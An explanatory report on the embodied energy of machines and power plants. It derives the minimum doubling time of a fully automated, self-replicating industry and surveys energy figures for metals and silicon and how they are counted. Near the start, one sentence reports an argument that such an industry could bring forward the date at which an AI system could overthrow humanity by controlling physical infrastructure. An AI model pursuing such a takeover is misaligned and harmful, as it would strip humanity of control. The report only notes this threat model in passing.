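# Embodied energy of machinery and how fast an automated industry could double

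## What is embodied energy, and why does it limit how fast industry can double?

Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a thing, from mining the ore to finishing the product. Engineers usually give it in megajoules (millions of joules) per kilogram, or MJ/kg. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on household electricity bills, is 3.6 megajoules, so a one-tonne machine with an embodied energy of 100 MJ/kg took about 28,000 kilowatt-hours to make. Most of that energy has escaped as waste heat by the time the machine leaves the factory, so "embodied" refers to the energy used to make the machine, not the energy stored in it.

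Power plants have embodied energy too, in their steel, concrete, copper and silicon. An ordinary factory can ignore this because it buys its machines and electricity, but an industry that makes all its own machines and power plants, and takes no energy from outside, has to supply the energy itself. To double, it has to spend as much energy again as went into everything it already has, so its doubling time can't be shorter than the time its existing plants need to supply that energy.

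### Who asks the question

Most people who ask about this floor want to estimate how fast robots could multiply once they can do all physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It argues that the loop's speed matters partly because a country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive military lead if the loop ran fast. It also argues that a faster loop would probably bring forward the date at which an AI system could overthrow humanity, because many ways of doing so depend on controlling new physical infrastructure.

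The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production completely, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise the growth rate dramatically even if nobody automated research. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *The Industrial Explosion* on energy grounds, saying that its minimum doubling time might be much too low for a factory that runs on solar panels.

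### Machines that build machines

The idea of such an industry is older than the current interest in AI. Engineers working on the NASA study *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) asked how to identify every function a machine must perform to copy itself, and whether the Moon's raw materials would allow all of them. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt worked out a version for the Earth. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the smallest workable version paired a broad field of solar cells with a colony of many kinds of specialized machine, which Lackner and Wendt called auxons. The colony would use sunlight, dirt and air to extend the array and build more auxons.

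Lackner wanted to lock up carbon dioxide in solid form. He explained in Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* that the job needed so much machinery that buying or manufacturing it would bankrupt anyone who tried, so the machinery would have to make itself.

The automated industry considered here has the same structure. Its power plants and machines, including the computers that do the thinking, handle all the mining, smelting, machining, assembly and construction without human workers. All its energy comes from its own power plants. No single robot has to be able to copy itself, and Forethought doubts that one could. It expects a whole set of factories to do the copying together, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

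### How to measure it

The embodied energy of a kilogram of metal depends on whether the analyst counts primary or delivered energy. Primary energy is the energy in the fuel or other natural source before any conversion losses. Delivered energy is what reaches the user, for example as electricity at the factory. A power station that burns fuel turns only a third to a half of the heat into electricity, so one unit of electricity often counts as two to three units of primary energy. Suppose a handbook lists a machine at 100 MJ/kg of primary energy, all of it used to generate grid electricity at 2.5 units of fuel per unit of electricity. Making the machine then took 40 MJ/kg of electricity. Either figure is correct, but a calculation that mixes them is wrong by a factor of 2.5. Calculations for an industry that runs on its own electricity should use delivered figures throughout. Harald Desing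 and Rolf Widmer, at the Swiss materials laboratory Empa, likewise convert everything to electric equivalents when they model a fast switch from fossil to solar power.

Desing and Widmer (2022), in *How Much Energy Storage can We Afford?*, also define energy payback time in the standard way, as the time a solar installation takes to supply as much energy as was used to install it. The definition applies to any power plant. A plant that delivers one megawatt on average and took one megawatt-year of energy to build has a payback time of one year.

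Specific power is the power a machine uses per kilogram of its own mass, in watts per kilogram (W/kg). Here it has to be averaged over the whole week, including idle hours. A lathe that draws 10 W/kg while cutting, and cuts for 40 of the week's 168 hours, averages about 2.4 W/kg.

A quantity growing exponentially at a steady rate r doubles every 0.693/r, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A growth rate of 0.8 per year therefore means a doubling about every ten months. Binder uses these figures in the first part of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Because the growth compounds continuously, the quantity grows 2.2-fold in a year, rather than by 80%.

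### The floor, step by step

Let the industry's power plants deliver a total power P, and let all of it run machines.

Start with the plants. If their payback time is T, then by definition the energy that went into building them is P × T.

If the machines have a specific power p, a supply P can run P/p kilograms of them. Each kilogram has an embodied energy e, so building the machines took P × e/p of energy. The ratio e/p is a time, since joules per kilogram divided by watts per kilogram gives seconds. It is the machines' breakeven time, which is how long a machine must run to use as much energy as it took to build.

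Adding the two gives the embodied energy of the whole system:

E = P × (T + e/p)

Now let the industry put a share s of its output into new plants and machines, while the rest goes to other uses. Then s × P of its power is turning into new embodied energy at every moment. Assume for now that nothing wears out. The growth rate is the rate of addition divided by the stock, and P cancels:

r = s / (T + e/p)

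doubling time = 0.693 × (T + e/p) / s

Because P cancels, the minimum doubling time does not depend on the industry's size. A one-megawatt colony and an industry larger than today's world economy have the same minimum if they use the same methods.

For the derivation to count each joule once, e must be the energy that passes through the factories while they make a machine. Adding a share of the factories' own embodied energy to e would count that energy twice, because the stock E already includes it.

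Desing and Widmer use nearly the same equation for what they call a solar engine. In each time step of their model, new solar capacity equals the power invested, multiplied by the length of the step and divided by the payback time. Without fossil energy, the engine grows at a rate equal to the reinvested share divided by T. Their equation has no e/p term because they model the energy system without the machines it powers. They also show that if society takes all of the solar output for its own use, the engine grows linearly, at a pace set by the fossil investment. *A Net Energy-based Analysis for a Climate-constrained Sustainable Energy Transition* (2015) defines a counterpart to s, the "renewable energy investment ratio", as the fraction of available energy that a society chooses to put into building renewable supply.

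### An example in round numbers

This example assumes a payback time T of 1 year, an embodied energy e of 100 MJ/kg and a specific power p of 10 W/kg. These numbers are illustrative and describe no particular technology.

One megawatt of supply then runs 100 tonnes of machines. The machines embody 10 million megajoules, which one megawatt takes 116 days to deliver, so e/p is 116 days. The power plants embody a full year of their own output, which brings the total to 481 days of output. The power plants account for about three quarters of that. If the industry reinvests everything, it grows at a rate of 1/481 per day, or 0.76 per year, and doubles in 0.693 × 481, or about 333 days. The doubling time is shorter than 481 days because new plants and machines start to contribute before the doubling is complete.

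If the industry reinvests only a quarter of its output, the doubling time is four times as long, about 3.7 years.

Halving each input in turn, with the others left at their starting values, shows how much each one matters.

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None (T = 1 year, e = 100 MJ/kg, p = 10 W/kg, s = 1) | 333 days |
| Payback time T halved | 207 days |
| Embodied energy e halved | 293 days |
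| Specific power p halved | 414 days |
| Reinvested share s halved | 667 days |

With these numbers, the power plants add more to the doubling time than the machines do. Even if the machines took no energy to make, the doubling time would fall only to 253 days (0.693 × T). Machines that stand idle much of the time can add more than the plants. At the single-shift lathe's 2.4 W/kg, e/p rises to about 486 days, which is longer than the plants' payback time, and the doubling time rises to about 590 days.

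### An industry that outran its floor

Michael Dale and Sally Benson at Stanford University compared the electricity that the world's solar panels produced with the energy used to make and install new ones. According to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013), they estimated that the industry used 75% more energy than it produced around 2008 and probably became a net producer only in 2012. In the symbols above, r × T is the energy an industry uses for expansion divided by the energy it produces. For solar panels around 2008, r × T was about 1.75, so the industry was growing 1.75 times as fast as it could have grown on its own output.

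The solar industry could do so because most of the energy for its expansion came from fossil fuels, according to *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013). A young automated industry could likewise draw energy from the existing grid and, for a while, double faster than the formula allows. The grid's energy stops helping once the industry is much larger than the grid.

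### Why it is a floor and not a forecast

The following sections look for real values to replace the round numbers. The embodied energy e depends on the materials in a machine and the work of turning them into parts, which differ a good deal between a steel press and a robot full of chips. The payback time T varies with the kind of power plant, and it has to cover any storage that a solar-powered industry needs at night. The specific power p depends on what the machines do and how many hours they run. All three figures also depend on how the analyst counts. *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment of Photovoltaic 2020* (2020), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS), warns that the international standards for such studies leave analysts choices that can change the results. The share s depends instead on what the industry's owners want, because any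 output they order as houses or missiles does not become new factories.

Even with perfect inputs, the formula would give only the shortest doubling time that the energy supply permits. It leaves out everything else that could hold an industry back, such as the lag between committing energy to a new plant and switching it on, shortages of particular materials, or missing know-how. Desing and Widmer likewise deliberately leave social, economic and material obstacles out of their model, reasoning that these could slow the transition but not speed it up.

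Of the factors the example leaves out, wear is the easiest to add. If a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate falls by d. At 5% a year, the doubling time of the fully reinvesting industry rises only from 333 to about 357 days. The doubling time of the industry that reinvests a quarter rises from 3.7 to about 5 years, because the same 5% comes off a much smaller growth rate. The right value of d is less clear. Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that buildings and pipelines weather at much the same pace whether or not anyone uses them, while equipment with moving parts wears roughly in proportion to its output. Official depreciation rates also include obsolescence as well as wear.

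The floor also depends on the design of the plants and machines that T, e and p describe, and a better design can lower it. A solar panel that takes half the energy to make has half the payback time, and in the example that alone cuts the doubling time by 126 days. A floor calculated from today's equipment therefore limits only an industry that copies that equipment. Finding a floor for all possible equipment would require knowing the least energy that physics and engineering allow.

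A short minimum doubling time also doesn't make fast doubling likely. In the Effective Altruism Forum cross-post of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, the poster commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely one is.

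## How much energy does a kilogram of metal or silicon take, and how low could it go?

The embodied energy e in the doubling-time formula includes the energy used to refine materials. Steel makes up most of the mass of ordinary machinery, aluminium and copper go into motors and power lines, and solar panels and chips need extremely pure silicon. Making a kilogram of steel from ore takes roughly 13 to 32 MJ, depending on the process and on how the analyst counts electricity. Compared with steel, a kilogram of aluminium takes several times as much energy, and a kilogram of the silicon in solar panels takes more than ten times as much.

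Chemistry limits how far better technology can cut these figures. Iron, aluminium and silicon occur in nature combined with oxygen, and removing the oxygen takes at least a certain amount of energy, whatever the process. Chemists calculate this thermodynamic minimum from the Gibbs free energy, which gives the least work needed to turn one set of substances into another at a fixed temperature and pressure. The U.S. Department of Energy (2015) notes that the minimum assumes ideal conditions and that commercial plants typically can't reach it. The department also estimates a "practical minimum", which plants might reach by adopting technologies still in development.

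The minimum energies below are for turning ore minerals into solid material at room temperature, calculated from standard free energies at 25 °C. They exclude the heat needed to melt a metal, because an ideal plant would recover all of it as the metal cooled.

### Steel

Blast furnaces make the iron for 72% of the world's steel, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel*. Ovens first bake coal into coke, which is nearly pure carbon. The furnace takes in coke and iron ore from the top and hot air from below. The coke burns to carbon monoxide, which strips the oxygen from the ore and leaves molten iron containing about 4% carbon. A basic oxygen furnace then turns the iron into steel by blowing oxygen through it to burn off most of the carbon.

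Crude steel took an average of 20.95 megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg) to make in 2024, according to the *Sustainability Indicators report 2025* from worldsteel, the steel industry's world association. Blast-furnace steel took 23.88 MJ/kg, and steel from scrap melted in electric furnaces took 9.84 MJ/kg.

These figures are close to primary energy. worldsteel writes in *Climate action data collection* that its method was the basis for ISO 14404, an international standard for measuring steel plants. Part 2 of that standard counts each megawatt-hour of electricity as 9.8 GJ, according to a manual for Thai steel plants from CTCN, the United Nations' climate technology network. The electricity itself carries only 3.6 GJ, so if worldsteel uses the same factor, as seems likely, its figures count each unit of electricity as about 2.7 units of energy.

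Converting these totals to delivered energy requires electricity's share of each. worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry* puts that share at 10–15% for the blast-furnace route and 50–70% for electric furnaces running on scrap. If those shares are on the same basis as the totals, blast-furnace steel takes about 22 MJ/kg of delivered energy and scrap steel about 6 MJ/kg. Mining, preparing and transporting the raw materials take additional energy, about 10% of the full total for blast-furnace steel and about 5% for electric-furnace steel.

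The thermodynamic minimum for making iron from ore is 6.6 MJ/kg. Splitting one mole of iron oxide (Fe₂O₃), the main mineral in iron ore, takes 742 kilojoules (kJ) of free energy and yields 111.7 grams of iron. The best blast-furnace plants use roughly 15 MJ/kg of delivered energy to produce cast steel, a little over twice the minimum, and the average plant uses more than three times the minimum.

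Some of the gap is lost heat. Molten steel holds about 1.4 MJ/kg, most of which escapes as the steel cools, and more heat leaves in the slag and exhaust gases. Coke ovens, ore preparation plants and rolling mills also use energy. Steelworks already reuse gases from the coke ovens and furnaces, which typically meet more than 60% of a plant's energy needs, according to worldsteel.

Most of the easy improvement seems to have happened already. Steelmakers used about 50 MJ/kg in the 1960s, and the average has fallen by 58% since then. But it hasn't improved lately, with worldsteel reporting 20.10 MJ/kg in 2007 and 20.95 in 2024. Small year-to-year changes mean little, because the average also depends on the mix of blast-furnace and scrap steel and on which companies report, and the dataset covers a little over 22% of world production.

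#### Steel without coal

An industry that runs on its own electricity could use hydrogen instead of coke to make steel. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Iron & Steel Decarbonization Technologies* describes a shaft furnace that removes oxygen from iron ore without melting it. With hydrogen as the reducing gas, the only by-product is water. An electric arc furnace then melts the iron and turns it into steel.

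Making iron with hydrogen takes an estimated 3.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per kilogram, or about 13 MJ/kg of delivered energy. The chemistry requires 54 grams of hydrogen for each kilogram of iron, and an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, uses about 50 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen, so the hydrogen takes 2.7 kWh. Heating the ore and melting the iron add roughly 0.8 kWh. The total is about twice the minimum and well below the 22 MJ/kg of an average blast furnace.

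In primary terms the comparison reverses, because at 2.5 units of fuel per unit of electricity, hydrogen steel takes about 32 MJ/kg, more than blast-furnace steel. The delivered figure is the relevant one for an industry with its own solar panels. Hydrogen steel is more expensive today. The International Energy Agency's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025* estimates that early commercial plants running entirely on hydrogen would cost 50–140% more than blast-furnace plants. The energy floor, though, depends on the amount of electricity used, not its price.

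### Aluminium

Aluminium comes from bauxite ore, which refineries dissolve in hot caustic soda. They filter out the waste, and the aluminium settles out as a hydroxide. Heating the hydroxide to about 1,000 °C drives off water and leaves alumina (Al₂O₃). Refining uses about 10 MJ of fuel per kilogram of alumina. A smelter needs about 1.9 kilograms of alumina for each kilogram of metal, so refining adds nearly 20 MJ per kilogram of aluminium.

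The smelter then feeds the alumina into a Hall-Héroult cell, a carbon-lined steel pot of molten salt at about 960 °C. A strong current runs from carbon blocks hanging in the salt to the bottom of the pot, where liquid aluminium collects. The oxygen from the alumina combines with the carbon blocks and leaves as carbon dioxide, so the cell steadily consumes the blocks.

The thermodynamic minimum for this step follows from a few numbers:

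1. Splitting one mole of alumina into aluminium and oxygen takes 1,582 kJ of free energy.
2. One mole of alumina contains two moles of aluminium, which weigh 53.96 grams.
3. Dividing the energy by the mass gives 29.3 MJ/kg, or 8.1 kWh/kg.

The carbon blocks supply 11 of the 29.3 MJ/kg. The oxygen in one mole of alumina combines with 1.5 moles of carbon, and forming that much carbon dioxide releases 592 kJ. Electricity has to supply the other 990 kJ, which comes to 18.4 MJ/kg (5.1 kWh/kg).

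A real cell uses about 60 MJ per kilogram of aluminium, roughly twice the minimum. Each aluminium atom needs three electrons, so a kilogram of metal takes 10.7 million coulombs of charge, and each volt across the cell adds 10.7 MJ/kg. A typical cell runs at about 4.2 volts, and about 5% of the current produces no metal, so the cell uses 4.2 × 10.7 / 0.95, or about 47 MJ/kg (13.2 kWh/kg), of electricity. It also consumes about 0.4 kilograms of carbon per kilogram of metal, with a fuel value of about 13 MJ.

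The reaction itself needs only about 1.2 of the 4.2 volts at the cell's temperature. About half a volt more makes it run at a useful speed, roughly 1.6 volts push the current through the molten salt, and the rest drops across the carbon and the metal conductors. Nearly all the extra voltage becomes heat. The cell needs some of this heat to warm the incoming alumina and to supply what the reaction absorbs, which raises the realistic minimum for electricity from 5.1 to about 6.3 kWh/kg. Operators deliberately let much of the remaining heat escape to keep a crust of frozen salt along the cell's walls. Better insulation would melt this crust, and the hot salt would then eat through the walls.

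Running a cell at a lower current would also save energy, because the voltage lost in the salt rises with the current. But the cell would make less metal each day, so the industry would have to build more cells for the same output. In the formula from the first section, this lowers both e for everything made of aluminium and the specific power of the smelters. A fast-growing industry might therefore use more electricity per kilogram in order to build fewer smelters, and the most efficient cell on the market isn't necessarily the one that gives the shortest doubling time.

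A typical aluminium smelter draws about 14 kWh/kg, including losses in converting grid power to direct current. Adding the carbon and the alumina refining brings the total to about 85 MJ/kg of delivered energy, or about 160 MJ/kg of primary energy if each unit of electricity takes 2.5 units of fuel. Using the best refineries and cells would lower delivered energy to about 75 MJ/kg.

An industry without coal or oil would also have to find its carbon elsewhere, or use blocks of a material that doesn't burn. Cells with such blocks would release oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, but electricity would then have to supply all 29.3 MJ/kg of the minimum.

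### Copper

The thermodynamic minimum energy for making copper from its most common ore mineral, chalcopyrite (CuFeS₂), is negative. Chalcopyrite is a sulphide. Reacting it with oxygen from the air gives copper metal, iron oxide and sulphur dioxide, and releases about 780 kJ of free energy per mole of copper, or 12 MJ/kg. An ideal plant could therefore produce useful energy while making copper. Much of the heat in a modern copper furnace already comes from burning the ore's sulphur and iron.

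In practice, copper takes roughly 30 MJ/kg of delivered energy, or about 55 MJ/kg of primary energy, because its ore contains so little metal. Much of the ore mined today is about 0.5% copper, so producing one tonne of metal means processing about 200 tonnes of rock. Trucks haul the rock to mills, which grind it to grains about a tenth of a millimetre across to free the copper minerals. The plant then mixes the powder with water and chemicals and blows air through it, and the copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise as a froth.

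Grinding takes on the order of 20 kWh per tonne of rock. At 200 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper, that is 4,000 kWh per tonne of copper, or 14 MJ/kg, about half of copper's total energy. Digging and hauling the rock raise the share to about three quarters. Electrorefining, the last step, dissolves impure copper in acid and plates it back out as nearly pure metal, which takes only about 1 MJ/kg.

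Physics doesn't require the grinding energy either. Even if the copper atoms were scattered one by one through the rock, separating them would take less than 0.5 MJ/kg in theory. Mills use more because only a tiny part of their energy goes into breaking rock, and the rest heats the rock, the water and the steel balls that do the grinding.

Copper production could in theory use much less energy, but that would require a better way to break up rock. The energy per kilogram also depends heavily on the ore. Rock with half as much copper needs about twice the digging and grinding, and ore grades are falling. *Energy limitations on materials availability* argues that the energy needed to extract materials from ore is a frequently overlooked and often decisive limit on their supply.

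### Silicon

Furnaces make silicon from quartz (SiO₂) and carbon by carbothermic reduction. An electric arc heats the mixture to around 2,000 °C, the carbon removes the oxygen from the quartz, and liquid silicon runs out at the bottom. This metallurgical silicon is about 99% pure and goes mostly into aluminium alloys and chemicals.

Splitting quartz takes at least 856 kJ per mole, or 30 MJ per kilogram of silicon, about the same as the minimum for aluminium. A furnace uses about 12 kWh (43 MJ) of electricity per kilogram of silicon, plus carbon with a fuel value of about 30 MJ. The total, about 73 MJ/kg of delivered energy, is roughly two and a half times the minimum. Much of the wasted energy leaves as hot gas and as carbon monoxide, which burns above the furnace.

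Solar panels need silicon with less than about one part per million of impurities, and chips need it purer still. Most producers purify it with the Siemens process. They react metallurgical silicon with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane (SiHCl₃), a liquid that boils at 32 °C, and distil it until it is extremely pure. They then pass the vapour, mixed with hydrogen, over thin silicon rods that an electric current heats to about 1,100 °C. The gas breaks down on the hot surface and deposits silicon, called polysilicon, which thickens the rods over several days.

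In the mid-2020s a good Siemens plant used around 55 kWh of electricity per kilogram of polysilicon, or about 200 MJ, not counting the furnace that made the metallurgical silicon. The theoretical minimum energy to purify silicon with 1% impurities is RT × [0.01 × ln(100) + 0.99 × ln(1/0.99)], where R is the gas constant and T here is the absolute temperature. At 25 °C this is about 0.14 kJ per mole, or 5 kJ per kilogram, so the Siemens process uses about 40,000 times the minimum.

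The difference comes from keeping the rods hot. They sit inside a steel vessel with water-cooled walls, because silicon would also build up on hot walls. The rods radiate heat into the walls for days, and the cooling water carries it away. Only a small share of the gas turns into silicon on each pass, so the plant has to cool, separate and purify the rest before sending it round again.

The waste comes from the equipment rather than the chemistry, so a different reactor can avoid much of it. In a fluidised-bed reactor, gas blows up through a bed of small silicon beads and keeps them moving like a boiling liquid. The gas, usually silane (SiH₄), breaks down on the beads at 600–700 °C, and the largest beads fall out as finished product. The beads have far more surface area than the rods, so silicon builds up faster, and the walls don't need to stay cold. These plants use roughly 15–20 kWh/kg,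 about a third of the Siemens figure. Their drawbacks include silicon dust, trapped hydrogen, and impurities that the beads pick up from the reactor walls.

The Siemens and fluidised-bed processes also need about 1.1 kg of metallurgical silicon per kilogram of polysilicon, which adds another 80 MJ. This brings total delivered energy to about 280 MJ/kg for the Siemens process and 145 MJ/kg for the fluidised bed. Energy use per kilogram has fallen much faster for polysilicon than for steel. Siemens plants used well over 100 kWh/kg in the 2000s. Turning polysilicon into wafers and chips takes much more energy, which a later section covers.

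### The materials side by side

Figures below are in MJ/kg. The steel averages come from worldsteel, converted to delivered energy as described above. The other figures are rounded values for typical plants, and individual plants can differ by 10–20%, or by much more for copper. Primary-energy figures count each unit of electricity as 2.5 units of fuel, except for worldsteel's averages, which probably use 2.7.

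| Material | Thermodynamic minimum | Best practice, delivered | Typical, delivered | Typical, primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore, blast furnace | 6.6 | 15 | 22 | 24 |
| Steel from ore, hydrogen | 6.6 | 13 | few plants yet | 32 |
| Steel from scrap | about 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Aluminium from ore | 29 | 75 | 85 | 160 |
| Aluminium from scrap | about 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Copper from ore | −12 | depends on ore | 30 | 55 |
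| Metallurgical silicon | 30 | 70 | 73 | 140 |
| Polysilicon | 30 | 145 (fluidised bed) | 280 (Siemens) | 650 |

The best steel plants and aluminium cells already use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, which no invention can get below. Gutowski, who studies manufacturing energy use at MIT, and his colleagues examined five materials, including steel and aluminium, and estimated that the sector could cut its energy use by only about 50%. He told MIT News that the best available technologies are now approaching the thermodynamic limits, which makes further gains difficult and costly.

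How much such a cut shortens the doubling time depends on the specific power of the machines. The machines in the first section's example use 10 W/kg, so every 10 MJ/kg of embodied energy adds 11.6 days to their breakeven time and about 8 days to the doubling time. Replacing average blast-furnace steel (22 MJ/kg) with hydrogen steel (13 MJ/kg) in an all-steel machine would therefore shorten the doubling time by about a week, and reaching the minimum of 6.6 MJ/kg would save about another five days. Both savings are small compared with a doubling time of 333 days, but they would matter more for machines that stand idle most of the time.

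Polysilicon is different because it enters the formula mostly through the payback time T of solar panels, and the first section's example was far more sensitive to improvements in T. The energy needed to make polysilicon could also still fall a lot.

### Why scrap can't help much

Scrap seems to avoid the minimum, because its oxygen has already been removed and a furnace only has to melt it. Melting steel takes about 1.4 MJ/kg and melting aluminium about 1.1 MJ/kg, and in theory a plant could recover even that heat. Real furnaces use more, but scrap steel still takes about a quarter of the delivered energy of blast-furnace steel, and scrap aluminium about 6% of the energy of new aluminium (see table).

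Making steel from scrap saves energy only because someone already spent energy making the scrap from ore. In *Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions*, Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues (2000) calculated minimums for steel from both ore and scrap. They wrote that scrap should be viewed as having "invested" energy because it was once ore, and that melting more scrap in a basic oxygen furnace may not save energy once that investment is counted.

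A stable economy can keep reusing this investment, because old cars and buildings return about as much metal as new ones need. A growing economy can't, since the scrap available today comes from the smaller economy of the past. Suppose machines last L years, the industry recovers all their metal, and its use of metal doubles every D years. The metal coming out of old machines now went in L years ago, when the industry used less metal by a factor of 2^(L/D). Scrap can then supply at most this share of current needs:

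scrap share = 2^(−L/D)

| Life of machines | Doubling every 35 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 91% | 18% | 3% |
| 10 years | 82% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20 years | 67% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The first column of percentages corresponds to growth of about 2% a year. At that rate, machines scrapped after 20 years could supply two thirds of the metal for new ones. If the industry doubled every year instead, they would supply about a millionth, and nearly all the metal would have to come from ore.

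Real recycling does worse than this formula predicts. Some metal rusts away, ends up in landfill or stays in the ground, and impurities build up in the rest. Copper from motors and wiring, for example, is hard to remove from molten steel and makes it crack during rolling. Factories can also remelt their offcuts straight away, but that metal came from ore only weeks before, so remelting it adds to the energy of the finished part instead of replacing new metal.

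Scrap could supply more of the metal early on, or if machines were short-lived. A young automated industry could melt down existing cars, ships and buildings until its needs outgrew that supply. If the industry doubled every year and its machines were built to last only a year, scrap could supply up to half of its metal, but the industry would have to make more machines to replace the worn-out ones.

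For the same reason, Gutowski's estimate is a weaker guide to a fast-growing industry. His team's estimated cut of about 50% relies partly on aggressive recycling, but an industry that doubles every year or two has to get most of its savings from better ways of processing ore.

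## How is embodied energy counted, and what does each method leave out?

The previous section's figures for metals come mostly from adding up the energy that furnaces, smelters and refineries use. That works for a metal because a few large plants use most of the energy. The energy behind a finished machine is harder to count because the machine contains hundreds of parts from different suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. Analysts use two methods. Process analysis adds up the measured energy of each production step. Input-output analysis uses national tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate the energy behind a dollar's worth of any industry's products.

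### Process analysis

To count the energy in a gearbox, a process analyst lists its parts, weighs them, and multiplies each weight by the energy per kilogram of its material. The analyst then adds the measured energy for casting, machining and heat-treating the parts, and the energy used by the suppliers of cutting tools, lubricants and transport. Those suppliers buy things too, so the analyst has to draw a boundary somewhere, and the energy left outside it is the truncation error. Manfred Lenzen writes in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI* that analysts usually choose the boundary believing that further stages would add little.

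Few analysts now trace the supply chain by hand. They connect their own measurements to a database such as ecoinvent, which describes thousands of industrial processes, and software follows the links between them. But if nobody recorded an input, the calculation omits it and everything upstream of it. Agez, Muller and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation*, give the example of an electric car whose production data include no research services or computers.

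### Input-output analysis

Government statisticians publish tables of how much each industry buys from every other. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's sales gives the inputs per dollar of output. The made-up economy below has two industries, and each supplies its own energy.

| Per $1 of sales | Materials industry | Machinery industry |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from materials | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Buys from machinery | $0.20 | $0.30 |
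| Uses directly | 12 MJ | 3 MJ |

Let x be the total energy behind a dollar of materials and y the total behind a dollar of machinery. Each total is the industry's own energy plus the energy behind whatever it buys:

x = 12 + 0.4x + 0.2y

y = 3 + 0.3x + 0.3y

The first equation gives x = 20 + y/3. Substituting this into the second gives 0.7y = 9 + 0.1y, so y = 15 and x = 25. A dollar of machinery therefore takes 15 MJ to produce, five times the energy the machinery industry uses directly. At a price of $10 per kilogram, that is 150 MJ/kg.

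Real tables have dozens or hundreds of industries, so analysts solve all the equations at once with matrices:

m = q × (I − A)⁻¹

Here q is the row of direct energy intensities (12, 3), A is the table of purchases, with suppliers in rows and buyers in columns, and m is the row of total intensities. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example, with semicolons separating rows:

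A = [0.4, 0.3; 0.2, 0.3]

(I − A)⁻¹ = [1.94, 0.83; 0.56, 1.67]

The second column of the inverse gives the total output needed to supply a dollar of machinery, which is $0.83 of materials and $1.67 of machinery, including the original dollar. Multiplying these amounts by the direct energy intensities gives 12 × 0.83 + 3 × 1.67, or 15 MJ again.

The entries in q must include each joule only once. Including both the coal burned in power stations and the electricity that factories draw from them counts the same energy twice. The doubling-time formula needs delivered energy, which comes from counting the electricity, rather than primary energy, which comes from counting the fuel.

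### Cutting the sum short

The inverse matrix is shorthand for a sum that never ends:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

Each term adds another round of suppliers. To make a dollar of machinery, the industry uses 3 MJ directly and buys $0.30 of materials and $0.30 of machinery. Its suppliers use 0.3 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.5 MJ to make these inputs. They buy $0.21 of materials and $0.15 of machinery, which take another 2.97 MJ to make, and so on. Stopping early gives the following truncation errors.

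| Counting stops after | Machinery, MJ per $ | Missed | Materials, MJ per $ | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct energy | 3.0 | 80% | 12.0 | 52% |
| 1 round of suppliers | 7.5 | 50% | 17.4 | 30% |
| 2 rounds | 10.5 | 30% | 20.5 | 18% |
| 3 rounds | 12.3 | 18% | 22.3 | 11% |
| All rounds | 15.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |

After the first few rounds, each round adds about 60% as much energy as the one before. This ratio is the dominant eigenvalue of A. The closer it is to 1, the more slowly the sum approaches its total, and the more energy an analyst misses by stopping early.

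The error is smaller for materials at every stage because the materials industry uses a larger share of its total energy directly. A process count is therefore usually more reliable for a kilogram of steel than for a machine made from it.

### How much process counts miss

Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, found that the truncation error depends on the product but can be around 50%. In his Australian data, counting about 100 direct suppliers was nearly enough for electricity generation. For the other products he tested, even counting two rounds of suppliers, or about 10,000 supply chains, missed 20–50% of the energy. The error for the made-up machinery industry is also in this range.

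Perkins and Suh (2019), in *Uncertainty Implications of Hybrid Approach in LCA*, cite an analysis of Australian homes by Treloar. He found that builders themselves used 12% of the energy, their suppliers 41%, the suppliers' suppliers 27%, and the next round of suppliers 8%. A count that stopped at the suppliers' suppliers would have missed about a fifth of the energy.

Other estimates are higher. According to Perkins and Suh, Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) estimated errors of 30–80% in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, depending on how they modelled the cut-off. They also found that stricter cut-off rules reduced the error only a little, and that leaving out service industries affected it significantly.

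Nobody knows the true energy of a real product, so none of these error estimates comes from comparing a process count with it. Perkins and Suh point out that analysts who had data on the missing inputs would have no reason to leave them out. Most estimates instead cut an input-output table short and compare the result with the full table, so they can be no more accurate than the table.

### What goes wrong with input-output tables

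An input-output table covers the whole economy, but one industry can include very different products. Australia's ship and boat industry makes navy vessels, ferries and aluminium dinghies, and the table gives all of them the same energy per dollar. In *Environmental Impact of Machinery and Equipment*, Liu, Jiang and Hertwich compared the international database EXIOBASE, which has seven machinery industries, with more detailed national tables. In the US table, greenhouse gas emissions per euro for individual kinds of machinery ranged from 0.29 to 3.7 times the EXIOBASE average for their group. These figures are for emissions, not energy, but the two depend on much the same fuels and materials.

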